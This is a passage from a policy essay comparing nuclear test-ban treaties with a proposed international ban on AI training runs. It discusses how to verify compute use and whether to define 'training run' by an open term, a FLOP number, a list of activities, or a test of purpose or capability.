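Chips do less useful work per hour in RL, so accounting for chip-hours can make an honest developer look guilty. An inspector who assumed 40 percent utilisation for chips that ran at 10 percent would find three-quarters of their time unexplained. The developer could explain the gap with detailed logs, which would also record which attempts went into which update. Inspectors need that information anyway if the treaty counts the writing of attempts as training.

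### Better monitoring and better spying

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in his essay *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare all large training runs. Even summary records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A rival could store the records and learn more from them later with better AI. Each government would therefore hold back data, leaving more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty could use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which would increase the fear of spying.

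Daley also argues that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismological finding. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Governments would likewise have to decide whether to tolerate a power meter that missed 13 percent of disguised runs.

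Daley doesn't show that this cycle would be strong enough to prevent a treaty. But the cycle fits the AI checks in one respect, because the most informative check available today also exposes the most. Inspectors who read the code can tell what the chips are doing without any new technology. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what leaves the site. The hashing device would do part of this, if it works.

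Daley also recommends joint testing before governments settle their positions. For the test ban, the Group of Scientific Experts started work in Geneva in 1976 and spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the CTBT's monitoring system. The negotiators could agree on that system even though they left "nuclear explosion" undefined. AI has no equivalent, and the power experiments of 2026 used single chips or simulations. Training methods change too quickly for a twenty-year programme, so he suggests short rounds of tests that countries could begin separately or unofficially.

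### Which definitions inspectors could check soon

The table assumes a declared site, a cooperative government and about two years to prepare.

| What the treaty counts | What inspectors would need | Could they check it soon? |
|---|---|---|
| any update to a model's parameters | a probe on every chip | perhaps, but the smallest job would count |
| one pretraining run, limit of 10^26 FLOP | chip counts, cloud records and power readings | fairly well |
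| one pretraining run, limit of 10^24 FLOP | detailed logs and access to code | only with intrusive inspections |
| RL, including the writing and grading of attempts | logs that link each attempt to an update | only with intrusive inspections |
| all training in a model's life | records of every earlier stage, with samples to re-run | for new models, if developers keep the records |
| the training of every model that supplied data | the history of all the text | no |

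The high limit is easier to check partly because a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 20,000 H100s for about five months. If inspectors could not account for a tenth of the chips' time, the unexplained computing would amount to 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit. Governments that want to start soon and keep inspectors away from their code would have to accept a limit near that level, which would cover RL poorly. To use MIRI's limit or count all of RL, they would have to let inspectors read the code and logs until less intrusive methods are ready.

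## Should a ban on training runs define its central term?

Inspectors could read every log in a data centre and still need a rule that tells them which runs to stop. The drafters of a ban could leave "training run" open, as the CTBT's negotiators left "nuclear explosion". They could instead define it with a number, with a list of acts, or by what a developer intends or achieves. A definition is probably the better choice, mainly because private companies would have to obey the ban. But every way of writing one has weak spots, which three cases bring out:

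- A company downloads a published model with 400 billion parameters, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train before the ban, and fine-tunes it on 60 billion tokens. This takes 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP, about 0.4 percent of the original training.
- Another company pretrains a new model with 20 billion parameters, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and then starts a long RL run. The model writes 8 trillion tokens of attempts, and the company trains it on the best tenth. Writing takes 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and updating 9.6 × 10^22. On 1,000 H100s at 10 percent of their top speed, the run lasts about seven weeks.
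- A third company pretrains a model of the same size with 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP and then continues pretraining in a hundred stages of 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP each. By the end it has doubled the original training.

The verdicts on these cases are inferences from the published drafts and the history of the test ban, not claims that the drafters make.

### Leaving the term open

Suppose a treaty banned "any large training run" without defining the term. This wording would be most effective against the training split into a hundred stages, because the company would have no figure to stay under and other governments could reasonably say that it had carried out one large run in small pieces. The RL run would probably count too, since a continuous seven-week job is a training run in the ordinary sense. It is doubtful whether the fine-tune would count. It is large compared with what most companies do but tiny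 compared with the model's earlier training, and each government would choose the comparison that suited it.

An open term also survives technical change. The words "any other nuclear explosion" date from 1963 and still cover weapons designed since. A precise definition of a training run written in early 2023 might have counted only pretraining, because post-training used little computing at the time. That definition would have missed much of what developers have done since. Governments can also later read an open term more strictly without amending it, as they did with the Australian wording in 1995.

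Leaving the term undefined may also be the only wording that rivals can sign. The published limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and any figure in that range would favour some countries over others. A country with efficient training methods could accept a low limit more easily than one that makes up for weaker methods with more chips. The nuclear powers had the same trouble agreeing on a yield limit, and they eventually agreed on a text without one.

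An undefined term works only if the people who apply it already know roughly what it means. By 1996 there had been more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and the five powers had spent two years arguing about the smallest ones. The American reading, which the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* repeats from US fact sheets, gives the term a fairly exact meaning outside the treaty, at least for one side. Governments have never negotiated what a ban on training runs would still permit, so anyone interpreting the term would have no such record to consult.

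Companies also need to know the rule before they act. When officials are unsure whether a nuclear experiment is legal, they can ask their government's lawyers, who help decide how the country interprets the treaty. A company has no say in that interpretation, and under a law like the one Sanders and Casar outlined, its engineers could go to prison if they guessed wrong. Each government would therefore have to write a definition into its own law. The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for other purposes, and California uses 10^26. If two countries adopted those figures for a ban, one would allow training runs ten times as large as the other, yet both could claim to respect the treaty. Companies would then have a reason to train in the country with the higher limit.

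This second argument is an inference, but Daley has a related worry. He expects opponents of an AI agreement to cite every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. An undefined term would give them many to cite, as the undefined "nuclear explosion" did for opponents of the test ban in the US Senate.

### A number

Suppose instead that the treaty limits a new model's total training to 10^24 FLOP, counting the compute used to generate attempts in RL, and allows older models already above that limit another 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tune would then exceed its allowance by 44 percent. The company with the hundred stages would break the rule during the fifth stage. The RL run would bring its model to 1.016 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2 percent over the limit.

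All three companies could work this out before they started, which is the main advantage of a numerical limit. But runs on opposite sides of the limit can produce almost equally capable models. If the model in the RL run wrote 7.6 trillion tokens of attempts instead of 8 trillion, and the company again trained it on the best tenth, the total would be about 9.95 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit, and the model would be almost as capable. Inspectors who could measure the total only to within 30 percent, the error that the European Commission accepts, could not tell whether it exceeded the limit.

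The drafters don't treat their own figures as settled either. In an August 2025 talk about an early version of the MIRI draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) put the number of chips that anyone could keep unmonitored at about eight H100s. The draft he published with colleagues three months later sets the limit at 16. Scher and colleagues suggest that a real treaty might leave such details out of its main text. They point to the NPT, under which each country settled the details of inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

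### A list

Scher also starts a list in his talk. He says one way to define the dangerous activities is to ban big training runs but allow inference and small experiments. He adds that this works only as long as nobody has trained a dangerous model, because after that governments would also have to worry about inference.

A list of activities would be easy for engineers to read, but they also choose what to call their own activities. The third company could call its hundred stages fine-tuning, security updates or continued pretraining, whichever the list allowed. The RL run uses 77 percent of its computing to generate attempts, which a list that permits inference seems to allow. A list that bans all fine-tuning of older models would forbid both the 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP job and a bank's afternoon of training on customer letters. To separate them, the drafters would have to specify sizes, and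 Scher's words "big" and "small" already suggest a numerical limit.

The drafters also need to decide whether acts missing from the list are legal. If they are, developers will look for methods the drafters had not heard of. If not, even harmless new methods will have to wait for approval, as the MIRI draft's whitelist would require for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

### A test of purpose or capability

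Arms-control treaties sometimes ban things by their purpose. Scher and colleagues cite a protocol that prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. An inspector can learn something about a laser's purpose from its design, but no part of a general-purpose model shows what its developer wanted it for.

The MIRI draft nevertheless contains such a test alongside its numerical thresholds. Article I forbids governments to develop superintelligence, or seek to, "by any means". It also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" it, as the rest of the agreement describes them. If a treaty had only this article, the fine-tune would be legal for a company that wanted to translate contracts and illegal for one that wanted to automate AI research, even if both used the same data.

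A test of the finished model's capability would be more objective, but it would reverse some of the results. Doubling a model's pretraining on similar text may improve it only slightly, so the hundred stages might be legal. The much smaller fine-tune might be illegal if the company chose its data well. Supporters of a ban might prefer these results, since they worry about capability. But the test could be run only after the training, when the company already had the model.

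| Drafting choice | Large fine-tune | Long RL run | Hundred small stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| open term | unclear | probably forbids it | forbids them if governments look at the whole |
| number, counting all training of the model | forbids it | forbids it, by less than 2 percent | forbids them from the fifth stage |
| list | depends on what it says about older models | may forbid the updates and allow the writing | depends on what the company calls them |
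| purpose or capability | depends on the company's aim or later tests | depends on the company's aim or later tests | may allow them |

### A treaty that dropped the word "explosion"

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 22 January 2021, uses a broader term than the CTBT and also leaves it undefined. Under Article 1, as given in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a state promises never to develop, test, make, acquire or keep nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device. The CTBT bans a "nuclear weapon test explosion", but this article bans testing without mentioning explosions, which raises the question of whether it also bans subcritical experiments and computer simulations.

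Evans (2020), in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT*, traces how the negotiators arrived at this wording. The first draft, of May 2017, copied the CTBT's prohibition. Brazil, Cuba and Ecuador wanted a broader one, and Ecuador asked for an explicit ban on subcritical tests. Sweden and Mexico wanted no clause on testing, because they thought the CTBT already covered it and feared that a second rule might weaken that treaty. The conference adopted the wording Guatemala called for, which everyone could accept, partly because it didn't resolve their disagreement.

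Lawyers have disagreed about it since. Rietiker and Mohr (2018), in *Ban Treaty Commentary*, conclude from the missing word that the treaty prohibits subcritical and computer-simulated tests. Cuba formally declared the same interpretation when it ratified the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on testing* argues instead that "test" covers only explosive testing with a nuclear chain reaction. Rietiker and Mohr also ask whether the drafters should have defined their most important terms, at least by referring to existing treaties.

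Evans finds support for both readings. The negotiators deliberately moved away from the CTBT's wording, which suggests that they wanted a wider ban. On the other hand, their treaty bans testing *nuclear weapons*, and in ordinary language a weapon is a complete device that can explode. A scientist who squeezes a piece of plutonium in a steel vessel is testing a material rather than a weapon. The negotiators could also have named such experiments, as a 1997 model convention did when it explicitly banned subcritical and simulated tests. Evans concludes that nobody can be certain the word "test" covers them.

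The dispute matters less because the same sentence also bans developing nuclear weapons. Evans thinks this covers subcritical experiments and simulations, and the Ban Monitor agrees. But "develop" is also undefined. Evans cites one commentator on the Chemical Weapons Convention who thinks development begins only at an advanced stage, when the work has a recognisable purpose. Others hold that even early research for a weapon counts as development. Austria warned during the talks that an explicit ban on research could harm peaceful nuclear science.

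The 2017 treaty suggests that a ban on training runs could make up for a vague verb by adding overlapping ones. A rule against training, fine-tuning, merging or otherwise improving a model above the limit would leave less room to argue over what a "run" is, but people would then argue over "improving", just as they argue over "develop". Vagueness was also easier for the 2017 negotiators to accept, because no nuclear-armed state took part and so none of the participants had experiments to protect. An AI treaty would need the United States and China, whose companies train the largest models.

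### Combining the four

The four choices can be combined. The combination described here is again an inference, though parts of it appear in existing drafts. The treaty's main article would forbid training above a limit. An annex would contain the figure and the counting rules, and governments could revise the annex without renegotiating the treaty. A general clause would forbid anyone to divide, rename or relocate training to avoid the limit. A list of examples would illustrate the rule without replacing it. Capability tests would help officials decide when to lower the figure, but would not be used to decide whom to punish.

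All three cases would violate such a text, though the RL run would do so only if inspectors could measure it closely. The clause against evasion would bring back some vagueness, because a company that updates its model every month in good faith may look like one that is splitting a run, and officials would have to consider its intentions. But the counting rule would already settle most cases, so few would depend on that clause.

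Developers could also ask an international body beforehand whether the ban covered a planned job. If the body published its answers, with trade secrets removed, companies would gradually learn how it decided hard cases. After some years governments would have the shared practice they lack today, and leaving the term open would be less risky.

### Where the comparison with nuclear tests breaks down

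When the nuclear powers could not agree on a permitted yield, they could all accept zero, which k = 1 gave a physical meaning. Negotiators of a training ban have no similar fallback, because even the smallest fine-tuning job changes a model's parameters. They could choose a round number by convention, as countries do with speed limits, but someone would first have to establish that convention.

That argument is an inference from the two technologies. Scher makes a related argument about danger, comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so Scher concludes that governments should brake early. This supports a low limit, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

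Scher also points out that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI. McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper, adds that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments. A training ban would also apply to many more organisations than a nuclear test ban does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

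A lot of money is also at stake. Scher contrasts the market for CFCs, worth about $10 billion around the time of the 1987 agreement to phase them out, with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia's shares in 2025. The size of a market and the price of a company are different measures, but companies with that much to lose would pay good lawyers to examine every word of a definition. No weapons laboratory has had a comparable reason to do so.

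Nuclear tests and training runs also differ in what they leave behind. A government that carries out a forbidden nuclear test keeps what its scientists learned, and nobody can confiscate that. A forbidden training run leaves a model, which inspectors could order the developer to delete. But at two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Daley warns that if inspectors detect a run only after someone has copied the model, the detection comes too late to serve as a warning.

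A treaty might therefore have to ban keeping or using a model from a forbidden run, just as the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans possessing nuclear weapons as well as testing them. It would then partly ban objects, but inspectors who found such a model would still need the training records to prove that the run was forbidden.

### What the two bans still have in common

A nuclear test ban and a ban on AI training runs both stop an activity that produces new capability but leave existing capability in place, so they favor whoever is already ahead. Under either ban, permitted work can look much like forbidden work to outsiders, and wherever negotiators set the limit, some countries can do more within it than others. These similarities are inferences from the two sets of rules, and they have more to do with how governments bargain than with how the technologies work.

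Daley adds two more similarities between training runs and nuclear tests. First, a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. He doesn't expect this similarity to last, because extra inference can also add abilities. Second, governments can test monitoring methods together before they agree on a treaty.

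Scher cites the nuclear treaties only to show that a treaty on AI is not a crazy idea, since governments have accepted inspections and limits on dangerous technology before. He doesn't claim that this precedent makes an AI treaty easy.

### Doubts about nuclear precedents

Some people think the comparison does more harm than good. McNamara cites Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, among those who see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence. On this view, the failure of an AI running a power grid could be serious without being a catastrophe for humanity, and talk of nuclear weapons distracts from such realistic dangers. Other critics he describes accept that AI needs new rules but think lessons from a different field get in the way of writing them. McNamara partly disagrees, because he thinks the Cold War still offers useful ideas,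 such as reciprocal steps to reduce risk and a moral taboo against the worst uses.

Another reason for doubt is that governments negotiated nuclear treaties after everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas a ban meant to prevent superintelligence has to come before anyone can demonstrate the danger. Scher concedes that not everyone yet sees AI as dangerous.

Daley calls his analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality, since each side could destroy the other and neither expected that to change. But a country that hopes for a lasting lead in AI may see no reason to accept limits. Scher thinks such a lead would be worthless, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners along with everyone else. Their disagreement depends on whether the leading country would expect to control the AI it built, since Scher's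 argument would not persuade a government that was confident it could.

These objections bear mainly on whether governments would want a ban at all. If Afina and Lewis are right about the danger, a ban on large training runs is unnecessary, however well drafted. The objections are weaker as reasons not to learn from the test ban's wording, because diplomats and lawyers argue over undefined terms in much the same way whatever the technology. But Daley's point does affect the wording. The nuclear powers could tolerate an undefined term partly because they had all come to accept a ban without a threshold. A government that expected to win the AI race would be more tempted to exploit any ambiguity in the text, which is another reason to define the term.
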